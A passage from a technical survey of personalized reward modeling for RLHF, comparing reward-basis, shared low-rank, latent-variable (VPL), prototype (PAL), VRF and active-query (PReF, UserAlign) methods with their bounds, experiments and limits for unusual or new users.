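The objective rewards any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses, whether or not it has to do with taste. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code formatted the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. Every column of the basis converged on the direction that encoded this formatting difference, which also inflated the measured accuracy.

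Eldagla and colleagues found another mistake, in an optional penalty that keeps the basis close to the pretrained reward model. The code took the penalty's reference direction from an internal layer instead of the layer that outputs the reward. They corrected both mistakes before comparing LoRe with their own method.

In that method, Reward Basis Decomposition, each user's weights are a sum w_u = w̄ + δ_u. All users share w̄, and V w̄ is called the population direction. The term δ_u is user u's departure from w̄. Separate penalties on the size of V w̄ and V δ_u let the developer allow a strong shared preference while keeping individual departures small. Setting every δ_u to zero gives everyone the same reward function, so the developer can easily measure how much the individual terms contribute to the method's predictions.

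Bose and colleagues also show how to learn a basis without explicit reward functions. The formula for the optimal policy can be rearranged to express a response's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in comparisons. One can therefore fine-tune K policies directly to serve as the basis functions and learn the user weights along with them. This would produce models that can write responses as well as score them, but it would require training K language models instead of K columns of numbers. Bose and colleagues derive the objective for this method but report experiments only for reward functions.

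### Sharing inside the network's parameters

In LoRe, low-rank adaptation changes the backbone in the same way for every user. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, instead give each user their own adaptation and share only part of it. Suppose the reward model has a weight matrix with d₁ rows and d₂ columns, which starts at Θ_init. User u's version is

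$$\Theta_u = \Theta_{\text{init}} + B\,W_u$$

where B has d₁ rows and k columns and is the same for all users, while W_u has k rows and d₂ columns and belongs to one user. The columns of B are common directions for changing the parameters, and W_u determines how this user's model changes along them. Training fits B and all the W_u together to the users' comparisons.

If the weight matrix has only one column, d₂ is 1 and W_u shrinks to k numbers. The update then has the same form as a linear reward basis, with B in the role of V. With larger matrices, users have much more freedom. For d₁ = d₂ = 4,096 and k = 8, the numbers to be learned are:

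| Method | Shared by all users | For each user |
|---|---|---|
| A full matrix for each user | 0 | 16,777,216 |
| A separate low-rank update for each user | 0 | 65,536 |
| Shared B, individual W_u | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Linear reward basis with eight functions | 32,768 | 8 |

For small updates, a user's reward is now approximately the starting reward plus a weighted sum of fixed functions, with the entries of W_u as the weights. The sum is not exact because the network's output is nonlinear in its parameters. In this example it has 32,768 terms, so the shared update can express many more tastes than eight basis functions can, but it needs much more data from each person.

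Liu and colleagues prove how well the method works, assuming that the reward changes smoothly with the parameters and that the users' true parameters are bounded. They also assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model or a similar rule, and that there are enough comparisons to reliably tell reward functions apart.

The bound includes the error that results when the users' true updates do not all have the form B W_u. All N users' true updates, placed side by side, form one wide matrix. Σ_tail is the total squared size of what the best approximation of this matrix with a single shared B leaves out. It is zero if the users share k directions. Another quantity, ν, measures how strongly the weakest of the k shared directions appears in the average user's update. If ν is small, that direction is hard to find.

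The result concerns the gap between the true reward a user would get from a target policy, such as the best possible one, and the reward they get from the policy trained for them. To guard against errors in the fitted rewards, the method trains each policy for the worst case among all reward functions close to the fitted one. With n comparisons per user, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap averaged over users is at most

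$$\sqrt{\;\frac{k\,(d_1/N + d_2)}{n\,\nu} \;+\; \frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_{\text{tail}}}{N}}\;}$$

The first term shrinks as users supply more comparisons. For a given accuracy, the number needed from each user grows in proportion to k(d₁/N + d₂), compared with d₁d₂ when each user has a full matrix of their own. With the sizes above and 1,000 users, this is a reduction by a factor of about 500. The users divide the cost of learning B among themselves, which is why d₁ appears divided by N. The cost of learning W_u does not fall however many others take part. (Liu and colleagues state that the requirement grows as 1/ε for a permitted gap of ε, but the square root in their bound implies 1/ε².)

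The second term does not depend on n, so if users' tastes don't fit into k shared directions, more comparisons from the same users cannot remove it. The bound for an individual user also includes the squared size of the part of that user's update that the shared approximation leaves out. Averaging can hide this error. If 999 users fit perfectly and one does not, that user's error is divided by 1,000 in the average but counts in full in the user's own bound. All these results apply only to users whose comparisons helped determine B, so they give no guarantee for unseen users.

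The experiment has the same limitation. Liu and colleagues trained on the five most active labelers in the Reddit TL;DR data, with 5,373 comparisons each, and tested predictions of further choices by the same five. With Llama 3, their best variant was 74.65% accurate, compared with 73.25% for the best competing method. With GPT-J, an older model, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. The variants that performed best first trained a common update on everyone's data, then fitted the individual parts.

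These gains are small, and they come from labelers whom Stiennon and colleagues had trained to apply a common standard. People with more varied tastes might benefit more from individual updates, but their tastes would also be harder to represent with a shared B. Few chatbot users will make 5,000 comparisons.

### The people and prompts behind a basis

All these methods learn from particular people judging particular responses, so their results can change with either. Even the preferences people share transfer imperfectly between datasets. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a population direction to PRISM, where it predicted 63.3% of held-out choices, compared with 59.0% for the pretrained reward model. On Community Alignment, the same direction did worse than the pretrained reward model. The two datasets differ in their participants, prompts and how the responses were generated, and the experiment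 does not show which of these differences was responsible.

A smaller change in the data also affects the directions. When the researchers repeated the fit on the same training data with different random starting points, the population directions were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9999. Splitting the data into training and test sets differently lowered the cosine to 0.86, an angle of about 30 degrees. Directions that describe how individuals differ should be even less stable, because each depends on fewer people's choices.

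Joint learning also favors tastes that are common among the seen users. Suppose 1% of them share an unusual taste, and the current basis predicts their choices no better than chance. A new function that predicted these users perfectly would lower the average loss by about 0.007. A function that lowered every user's loss by 0.01 would reduce the average more, so with few functions available, training would produce that one instead. If none of the seen users had the unusual taste, a function for it would not lower the loss at all.

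Prompts limit the basis in the same way. If nobody in the training data asked for code, the comparisons contain no direct evidence of how people like their code commented, however many people took part.

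## Hidden user variables and prototype users

Some models replace the weighted sum of a linear reward basis with a neural network that computes rewards from a hidden vector describing the user. Others describe a user by their position among a few prototype users. Several of these models can represent preferences that a linear basis cannot, but it is often harder to tell whose preferences they cannot represent.

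### A hidden vector for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL), an influential latent-variable user model. In VPL, an encoder infers a hidden vector z from some of a user's comparisons. A decoder then takes z and the embedding of a response and outputs the reward r(x, y, z).

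For each comparison, the encoder merges the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses into one vector. An attention layer then combines these vectors and outputs a normal distribution, with a mean and a spread for each coordinate of z. The decoder receives a random draw from this distribution. In the language experiments, z had 512 or 1,024 coordinates, and the encoder inferred them from at most eight comparisons.

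To affect a choice, z has to interact with the response. If the decoder only added the same z-dependent number to every reward, that number would cancel in the difference between two rewards. The simplest interaction is e(x, y)ᵀVz, which is the linear reward basis with z as the user weights. A neural network can also represent more complicated interactions, such as a preference for short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones. Whether it learns them depends on the seen users' choices.

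Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z)-r(x,y_2,z)\big)\big]\;-\;\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

Here q is the encoder's distribution given the user's comparisons D_u, and y₁ is the response that the user chose over y₂. The first term is the log-probability of the user's choice under the Bradley–Terry model, averaged over draws of z. It favors encoders that put useful information about the user into z. The second term penalizes the encoder for departing from a distribution p(z), called the prior, and γ sets the strength of this penalty. With a prior that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, the divergence is

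$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\big)$$

where μ_j and σ_j are the encoder's mean and standard deviation for coordinate j.

The penalty grows with the square of the distance between the user's mean and the center. Placing a user 3 units from the center adds 4.5γ to the penalty. Going from chance to perfect prediction improves the first term by 0.69 per comparison. If training averages that term over comparisons, no improvement in prediction can offset the added penalty when γ is 1, but a large improvement can when γ is 0.1.

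Training can keep the average penalty low by placing common tastes near the center and rare ones further out. The encoder also learns to stay close to the prior when the comparisons contain little information about the user. So if an unusual user provides only a few ambiguous comparisons, the encoder tends to give them a vector close to those of more typical users.

The published language results do not show how strong this effect is. Poddar and colleagues set γ to 0.0001 in one language experiment and to zero, which removes the prior's influence, in the other.

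A flexible decoder can also produce rewards on very different scales for different values of z, which makes it harder to train one policy for all users. In experiments with simulated robots, the researchers replaced each option's reward with its average probability of being preferred to a sample of alternatives, which lies between 0 and 1 for every user.

### Recognizing a type of user

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on several qualities. Each simulated user cared about only one quality and chose whichever response scored higher on it. One test had two types of user, one that preferred helpfulness and one that preferred honesty, and the researchers removed the pairs on which the two types agreed. A second test had four types.

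With GPT-2, an old model even then, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices in the two-type test, compared with 49.8% for a single reward model. In the four-type test, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. VPL also did better than the single model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers given to the encoder. When they reversed half, the answers carried no information about the user, and the two did about equally well.

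These tests measure whether VPL can recognize which of a few user types from the training data produced a set of comparisons. Each new user was a new set of answers from one of those types, so no user had a new kind of taste.

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL can fail even at this. In their four-type test, the encoder returned nearly the same distribution for every user at each of three values of γ between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. This failure, known as posterior collapse, left VPL with 57.0% accuracy on a 3-billion-parameter backbone, compared with 57.1% for a single reward model. Kim and Kim suggest that the encoder has difficulty extracting a stable signal from noisy comparisons of long texts, and that the decoder can already predict many choices from the responses alone. Once the decoder ignores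 z, the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by copying the prior, and even a tiny γ pushes it to do so. Poddar and colleagues may have avoided this problem by setting γ = 0.

A vector that differs between users is not necessarily useful, though. In the two-type test with γ = 0.000003, 88% of the coordinates of z varied across users, but accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for a single reward model. (A single model could not reach 62% if two equally common types disagreed on every pair, so this dataset must differ from Poddar and colleagues' version.)

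To diagnose collapse, Kim and Kim reversed all of a user's choices and ran the encoder again. In a simple test about pets, a collapsed encoder returned the same distribution for both sets of choices, while a working encoder changed the sign of the mean and kept the spread the same. A linear basis with signed weights behaves like the working encoder automatically, because reversing the choices turns every Δ into −Δ, so a fit with a penalty symmetric around zero returns −w instead of w.

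Kim and Kim built this mirror property into training by penalizing encoders that violate it. They also made the distribution of z more flexible and let the decoder adjust how much z counts. With all three changes, accuracy in the four-type test rose to 61.6%, and the encoder did not collapse at any tested setting.

### Ideal points and prototypes

The ideal-point model, which Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, represents people and options as points in the same space and assumes that a person prefers whichever option is closer to them. Someone whose ideal answer is 200 words long prefers a 150-word answer to a 400-word one. A reward that is linear in length cannot express a preference for an intermediate length.

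Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, build users' ideal points from a few prototypes. In their first variant, PAL-A, a shared network f maps responses and ideal points into a common space. With a minus sign so that higher values are better, the reward is

$$r_u(x,y)=-\big\|f(x,y)-f(a_u)\big\|^2,\qquad a_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,p_k$$

The vectors p_k are K prototype ideal points learned from everyone's comparisons. Each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the user's ideal point a_u lies in the convex hull of the prototypes.

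Expanding the square shows how this relates to a linear reward:

$$r_u(x,y)=-\|f(x,y)\|^2+2f(x,y)^\top f(a_u)-\|f(a_u)\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when responses are compared. The first term is the same for every user, so only the middle term personalizes the comparison. The middle term is linear in f(x, y). If f is linear, the middle term is a weighted sum of K fixed functions, and PAL-A becomes a linear reward basis plus a reward function that all users share.

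The shared term lets users prefer a middle amount, but it also gives every user an ideal amount. A user who wants answers to be as long as possible would need an ideal length far beyond that of any real response, and the hull may not extend that far.

The second variant, PAL-B, has no ideal points. A network f maps the response to a vector, and K prototype networks g_k map the prompt to vectors. A user's reward compares the response's vector with a mixture of the prompt's vectors:

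$$r_u(x,y)=f(y)^\top\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,g_k(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,\big[f(y)^\top g_k(x)\big]$$

The expression in square brackets does not depend on the user, so it is a basis function, and w_u contains the user's weights. PAL-B is therefore a reward basis with prompt-dependent functions, as Bose and colleagues also showed. It restricts users to the convex hull.

Prototypes can also come from clustering. *P-GenRM* (2026) embeds many users' preferences, groups the embeddings with k-means, and uses each group's center as an initial prototype. Further training then adjusts these prototypes to represent the choices of nearby users.

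### How many comparisons a new user needs

Chen and colleagues prove a bound for new users of PAL-A when f is linear. They assume that the developer learns the shared parts from N users, then fits a new user's weights to m comparisons. The bound concerns the gap between the resulting average loss and the loss of the best possible shared parts combined with the best weights for each user. With embeddings of dimension D, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most

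$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

The second term implies that the number of comparisons needed from a new user grows in proportion to the number of prototypes K, not the embedding dimension D. The first term measures how well the shared parts carry over to new people, and it shrinks only as the number of seen users grows. With D = 4,096 and K = 8, it takes about 17 million seen users to bring this term below 1, the largest possible loss in the analysis. The method may work with far fewer users, but the bound does not guarantee it.

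The theorem also assumes that new users come from the same population as the seen users and that the compared items are spread evenly over a sphere. More importantly, it compares the model only with the best model that has K prototypes. If a user's ideal point lies outside the hull of even the best prototypes, the model can nearly match that benchmark and still predict the user's choices badly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to users outside the hull of the learned prototypes and suggest adding prototypes over time.

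Their main language experiment did not test this limit because, as in the tests of VPL, the model only had to assign each new user to a group already in the training data. The experiment used a version of the Reddit TL;DR data in which a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. With two prototypes and 10 comparisons from each new user, PAL-B predicted 91.6% of unseen users' choices, close to the 92.8% for seen users.

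### Adding uncertainty to a reward basis

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), the method of Lee and colleagues, combines an encoder with a reward basis. Each user is a normal distribution in a space shared by all users, and each of the K basis functions has its own normal distribution there. VRF obtains the user weights in three steps:

1. A small network turns each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i.
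2. VRF multiplies these distributions together, coordinate by coordinate. The user's mean is the average of the μ_i weighted by 1/σ_i², and the user's variance is 1/Σ(1/σ_i²).
3. VRF measures the distance from the user's distribution to that of each basis function, counting differences in both mean and spread. A softmax turns these distances into weights, with closer basis functions receiving more.

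Although the user is a distribution, the result is a single set of K weights. Uncertainty enters the reward through the disagreement among the basis functions. Let Δφ_k be the difference between the scores that basis function k gives to the two responses. VRF computes the weighted mean and variance of these differences,

$$\mu_\Delta=\sum_k w_{u,k}\,\Delta\phi_k,\qquad \sigma_\Delta^2=\sum_k w_{u,k}\,(\Delta\phi_k-\mu_\Delta)^2$$

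and predicts that the user prefers the first response with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right)$$

Suppose a user has equal weights on two basis functions, and the score differences between two responses are 3 and −1. The mean is 1, so an ordinary reward basis would predict a 73% chance that the user prefers the first response. The variance is 4, which lowers VRF's prediction to 65%. The adjustment never changes which response VRF favors, but it reduces the influence of comparisons like this one during training.

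This variance differs from uncertainty about the user. Someone who wants an equal mix of brevity and warmth gets a less confident prediction whenever the two conflict, even after hundreds of consistent answers. The spread of the user's own distribution affects the reward only through the weights.

VRF also replaces VPL's single standard normal prior with an equal mixture of the basis functions' distributions. The mixture draws an unusual user towards the places in the space that basis functions occupy, rather than towards a single center. When Lee and colleagues restored the standard normal prior, accuracy on PersonalLLM fell from 95.3% to 91.7%.

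The table compares VRF with a single reward model, VPL and PAL, all using the same backbone. It shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly for the most diverse PersonalLLM users and for the larger TL;DR training set.

| Method | PersonalLLM seen / unseen | TL;DR seen / unseen | PRISM seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 90.3 / 90.5 | 61.5 / 60.4 | 60.0 / 60.2 |
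| VPL | 86.4 / 86.9 | 58.7 / 56.7 | 59.6 / 58.8 |
| PAL | 88.8 / 89.3 | 61.7 / 60.6 | 60.8 / 60.8 |
| VRF | 95.6 / 95.1 | 63.3 / 62.4 | 62.1 / 61.6 |

VRF roughly halves the single model's error for unseen users on PersonalLLM, but the simulated users there suit a method that mixes basis functions. For real unseen users, VRF gains 2.0 points on TL;DR and 1.4 on PRISM. The PRISM result varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points between random seeds, so the advantage there is modest.

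VPL does worse than the single reward model in every column. Collapse alone would leave the two about equal, as in Kim and Kim's experiments, so something else must also have hurt VPL here.

VRF's gain on PRISM depends heavily on the adjusted loss. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, its average accuracy over seen and unseen users was 58.2% instead of 61.8%, below the single model's 60.1%. In most settings, VRF's predicted probabilities were closer to actual frequencies than the single model's. On PRISM, the average gap was 2.7 percentage points for VRF and 8.4 for the single model, although on the larger TL;DR set VRF's gap was slightly larger.

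### What lies outside each model

A user can be outside these models in different ways.

| Model | A user is outside when | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear basis with signed weights | Their reward is outside the span | The best-fitting reward in the span |
| PAL-A | Their ideal point is outside the prototypes' hull | An ideal point inside the hull or on its edge |
| PAL-B and VRF | Their reward is outside the basis functions' hull | A mixture of the basis functions |
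| VPL | No vector z makes the decoder produce their reward | Whatever the decoder computes from the encoder's z |

PAL-A can represent a user who is far from every prototype if a mixture of the prototypes matches that user's preferences. Suppose length is the only quality that matters, and two prototypes have ideal lengths of 100 and 400 words. An equal mixture exactly describes a user who wants 250 words. A user who wants 800 words is outside the range the mixtures cover. The closest available ideal is 400, so the model predicts wrongly whenever the midpoint between two answers' lengths falls between 400 and 800 words. For example, it correctly predicts that this user prefers 300 words to 200, but wrongly predicts that they prefer 500 to 700.

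VRF can treat a user far from every basis function as a clear match for one of them. Suppose two basis functions have distributions centered at −1 and 1 on a line, with equal spreads, and the softmax uses the squared distances directly. A user at 0 gets equal weights, and a user at 1 gets 98% of their weight on the nearer function. A user at 10, far from typical users, gets almost 100%. The variance σ_Δ² is then almost zero, so VRF makes almost no allowance for uncertainty in this user's rewards.

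No simple formula describes which rewards VPL's decoder can produce. VPL can fail an unusual user in two ways. The encoder may place them among familiar users, so the decoder produces a reward function that suits someone else. Or the encoder may return a vector in a region that training never covered, where nothing constrains the decoder's output to resemble anyone's preferences.

VPL's flexibility also removes a useful guarantee that a linear basis provides. If a linear basis can represent a user who likes brevity and another who likes warmth, it can represent someone who likes both, even if no such person was in the training data. In VPL, the point halfway between the two users' vectors need not produce that mixture, and tests with two or four fixed user types cannot show whether it does.

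An encoder returns a vector for every user, however unusual. It computes the vector in one pass, without checking how well it explains the user's choices, so the developer has to score the user's comparisons afterwards to see whether the decoder reproduces them. When a developer instead fits weights by minimizing the loss on those comparisons, the remaining loss shows how well the weights explain the choices.

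If new users spread over the basis functions much as seen users do, that is weak evidence of good coverage, because the softmax gives every user a largest weight, including users whom no mixture describes well. Lee and colleagues found this pattern on PRISM and concluded that their basis functions generalize.

A stable vector also doesn't show that the model has understood the user. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) reports that as the number of interactions rose from one to two, four and eight, the first few moved a user's inferred vector most and later ones mainly refined it. The same pattern could appear for a user whose answers are consistent but whose taste the decoder cannot express. In VRF, every additional comparison reduces the variance of the user's distribution, even if that comparison's mean contradicts all the earlier ones.

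## Estimating a new user's weights from a few comparisons

A developer can fit the weights directly to the user's answers instead of having an encoder infer the user's vector in one pass. With the basis frozen, this is a small calculation that statisticians understand well, but most users give so few answers that their weights are hard to estimate.

### A logistic regression with K unknowns

Suppose a new user has compared n pairs of responses. For comparison i, let s_i = VᵀΔ_i, the K differences between the basis scores of the chosen response and those of the rejected one. The developer looks for the weights w that minimize

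$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log\sigma\big(s_i^\top w\big)$$

This is a logistic regression with K unknowns. The loss is convex, so an optimizer cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one. Its matrix of second derivatives shows why:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)\,s_i s_i^\top,\qquad p_i=\sigma\big(s_i^\top w\big)$$

Each factor p_i(1 − p_i) is positive, and a matrix of the form s sᵀ never gives downward curvature in any direction, so the sum doesn't either. This isn't true when V and the weights are learned together.

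But the weights that best fit a few answers may predict the next one badly. When n is no larger than K, the vectors s_i are usually linearly independent, and some choice of weights then reproduces any pattern of answers. With ten weights, a perfect fit to 20 coin flips is still possible half the time. Once the weights reproduce every answer, doubling them lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Fitting then keeps increasing the weights, and the predicted probability of each observed answer approaches 1.

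The usual remedy is a penalty that pulls the weights towards the population average w̄:

$$\mathcal{L}(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w-\bar w\rVert^2$$

Suppose people are evenly split on brevity but generally like warmth, so that w̄ = (0, 1). A new user compares three pairs in which one answer is shorter by 1 unit and both are equally warm, and picks the shorter answer each time. Without a penalty, the brevity weight grows without bound and the warmth weight is undetermined. With λ = 1, a penalty that pulls towards w̄ gives (0.88, 1). The warmth weight stays at the average, which is the best available guess because the three pairs didn't differ in warmth. A penalty that pulls towards zero would instead give (0.88, 0). For a pair that differs only by 1 unit of warmth, the pull towards the average predicts that this user picks the warmer answer 73% of the time, while the pull towards zero predicts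 50%.

The penalty is equivalent to assuming that people's weights are normally distributed around w̄ with variance 1/λ. Its influence fades as the user gives more answers, because each answer adds a term to the loss while the penalty stays the same. The penalty puts people far from the average at a disadvantage, since they need to give more answers before the fit reflects their taste.

Eldagla and colleagues penalize departures from shared weights, as in the formula above. Bose and colleagues require the weights to be positive and sum to one. This stops the weights from growing, but a single answer can still push nearly all the weight onto one basis function.

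### Reward features

Barreto and colleagues call their version of the architecture a reward-feature model. They replace the final layer of a 2-billion-parameter language model with d output layers, whose outputs are the reward features. These features serve as basis functions, and a user's weights on them can be positive or negative. They train the network and the raters' weights together on comparisons labeled with anonymous rater codes. Developers can also add hand-written features, such as ones for safety.

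The researchers' bound, mentioned earlier in connection with the datasets, compares a model's average loss L_S on the training data with its average loss L_D over the whole population. The loss is capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If m raters give n answers each, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|L_D-L_S|\;\le\;\frac{1}{3m}\Big[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\Big(\frac{A}{n}+B\Big)}\Big],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

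A measures how much the loss varies across one rater's answers, averaged over raters, and B measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. Only A is divided by n, so more answers from the same raters give a more accurate estimate of how the model does for those raters, but they can't show how it does for other people.

The table shows the bound for a budget of 1,000 answers, with illustrative values of A = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

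| Raters | Answers each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.274 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

With 100 raters, even an unlimited number of answers from each would only bring the bound down to 0.042.

Collecting one answer per rater is not a practical way to learn a reward basis, though. Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as part of the model so that the bound applies to new users, which means each rater must also supply the answers used to fit their weights. If that takes ten answers, each rater gives eleven in total, and 1,000 answers are enough for only 90 raters.

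The formula above also holds only for a model chosen before seeing the data. For a model selected by training, g grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models in the class. In the researchers' general estimate, that logarithm is proportional to the product of the number of possible users, the number of possible prompts, and the square of the number of possible responses. This estimate is so large that the guarantee is uninformative, so they also prove a version for logistic regression on fixed embeddings. The error terms in that version shrink as the number of raters grows.

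### Experiments with simulated likes and dislikes

To control how much people disagree, Barreto and colleagues simulated users. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adjectives and the share of its words that also appear in the prompt. Each user either likes or dislikes each property and always picks the response with the higher total, so there are 8,192 possible users. The model was not given the 13 properties and had to learn its own features from the choices. In the standard setting, 60 raters labeled about 60,000 training pairs, each user liked each property with probability 0.7, and the researchers tested on 500 new users.

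A single reward model for everyone predicted 62.6% of the new users' choices. The next table shows the accuracy of a model with 32 reward features after different numbers of answers from each new user.

| Answers from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five answers or fewer, personalization did worse than ignoring the user altogether. The researchers fitted the weights by ordinary gradient descent, with no penalty towards the average. They point out that many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes can explain a few choices. A fit that stayed near the population's weights until the answers justified leaving them should have lost much less. (The result for 30 answers is uncertain by about 8 points either way.)

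Estimating a user's weights from ten answers worked better than the alternatives the researchers tried. Refitting the last layer of the single reward model for each user gave 62.9%, hardly better than leaving it unchanged, so features learned without rater codes seem not to capture most of what these users disagreed about. Small neural networks on a frozen backbone reached 55.4% at best with ten answers, and only 57.1% with 100. Two large language models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did about as well as chance when the prompt included ten of the user's earlier choices. The researchers suspect that the models relied on their own judgment of quality, which has little to do with whether a user likes adverbs.

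Accuracy also rose as the number of raters increased from 20 to 100. The researchers kept the number of answers per rater roughly constant, so the total grew about fivefold. The result agrees with the bound, but it does not show that spreading a fixed number of answers over more raters improves accuracy.

### New weights, same features

Barreto and colleagues claim that their model can adapt to people whose preferences are not reflected in the training data. The simulation supports this in one sense, since nearly every new user had a combination of likes and dislikes that no rater had. This is because the sixty raters cover less than 1% of the 8,192 possible users.

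In the experiment, every new user judged responses by the same 13 properties as the raters. With 60 raters, it is practically certain that some liked and some disliked each property, so the training choices contained evidence about everything these new users could care about. The experiment therefore shows that the model can recombine preferences found in its training data, but it doesn't show that the model can learn a new one. For example, a user who wants answers to end with a question cares about a fourteenth property, and new weights can capture that preference only to the extent that the learned features happen to correlate with it.

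Another test varied the probability that raters liked each property, while new users liked each one with probability 0.65. The mismatch hurt both models, but it hurt the single reward model far more. This result is useful to a developer whose raters have the same kinds of preferences as the eventual users, but in different proportions.

The researchers came closer to testing a new kind of taste when they used existing reward models as users. They trained on all but one of a set of reward models, eight in one dataset and ten in another, and then fitted the one left out from 50 answers. The left-out model's preferences need not be a mixture of the others'. Reward features matched or clearly beat both the single model and the refitted last layer in most cases. However, reward models have much in common, since developers train them all on human preference data to recognize good answers. The researchers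 had to discard every pair on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority.

### Choosing the next question

If users will answer only 10 or 20 questions, it makes sense to choose the questions carefully. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* does this with a method called PReF.

To build its basis, PReF first arranges the training choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. A singular value decomposition, which finds the best low-rank approximation of a table, gives initial weights for the users and initial scores for the pairs. PReF trains a network to reproduce these scores from the text, then adjusts the network and the weights together to maximize the probability of the observed choices. Results for new users varied much more from run to run when training started from random values instead.

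The decomposition needs many judgments of the same pairs, so for PRISM the researchers had GPT-4o play 50 participants for each pair. This produced about 110,000 choices and filled about 3% of the table.

For a new user, PReF fits the weights by logistic regression with a penalty that pulls them towards zero, not towards the population average. After each answer it computes the matrix of second derivatives of the penalized loss,

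$$H=\sum_{i}p_i(1-p_i)\,s_i s_i^\top+\lambda I$$

where I is the identity matrix. H is large in directions that the user's answers have already pinned down. For a candidate pair with score differences s, the uncertainty is √(sᵀH⁻¹s), and PReF asks about the pair for which it is largest.

Suppose λ = 1 and a user has answered four questions about pairs that differ only in brevity, by 1 unit. While the weights are still near zero, each p_i is about ½, so each answer adds ¼ to the brevity entry of H. The four answers raise that entry from 1 to 2, while the warmth entry stays at 1. Another brevity question has an uncertainty of √½, or 0.71, and a warmth question has 1, so PReF selects a warmth question next. PReF can create the pair by steering a language model to write one response that scores high in the most uncertain direction and another that scores low, so it does not need a stock of suitable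 pairs.

In the researchers' test, 15 questions chosen this way matched the performance of more than 40 random ones. The method selects questions based on uncertainty about the K weights, so it does not target qualities that the basis lacks. Detecting those qualities requires questions designed for that purpose.

The researchers compared PReF with other methods on 84 simulated users, each of whom preferred two traits, such as concision and humor. The table shows how often the personalized responses beat the starting model's for users left out of training.

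| Answers from the user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

VPL's encoder did as well as PReF with five answers but was no better with 20 answers than with 10, whereas PReF's fitted weights kept improving. On the simulated PRISM participants, PReF's responses won 76.7% of comparisons after five answers, while responses that followed the real participants' written instructions for their ideal assistant won 61.9%. Language models acted as both the users and the judges in these tests.

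The researchers also tested PReF with 28 volunteers, using the basis learned from the 84 simulated users. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and fitted weights to the volunteer's choices. Each of the other 15 pairs contained a GPT-4o response and a personalized revision of it. To make the revision, the researchers generated many versions with random traits and took the one with the highest reward for that volunteer. Volunteers preferred the revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

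This is encouraging for a basis learned without any human choices. But the comparison doesn't show how much the individual weights helped, because a revision selected for the average volunteer might also have beaten the original. Some volunteers chose the personalized response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The researchers suggest that none of their few traits may have mattered to the indifferent group. If so, better questions would not have helped those people.

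*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, which asks questions for a narrower purpose, to find the response a user would like best among 20 or 40 candidates for a single prompt. Each question asks the user to compare the current favorite with the candidate that could beat it by the most under any weights still considered possible. UserAlign stops when no candidate could win by more than a set margin. It can therefore leave weights undetermined if they would not change the choice of response.

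The number of questions needed depends on how fast the set of possible weights shrinks. A version of the set with a statistical guarantee allows for inconsistent answers, but it shrinks slowly. With two weights, a maximum weight length of 3 and 95% confidence, it cannot exclude any permitted combination of weights even after 20 answers. UserAlign therefore assumes that every answer is free of error and rules out all weights that disagree with it. This requires far fewer questions, but one careless answer can rule out the user's true weights. If the answers contradict each other and no weights remain, the method uses the weights that fit the answers best.

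### Learning where to start

PReF tries to learn more from each answer. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, try to make fewer answers necessary by learning a good starting point. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, trains the basis and a set of starting weights w₀ by rehearsing the arrival of new users:

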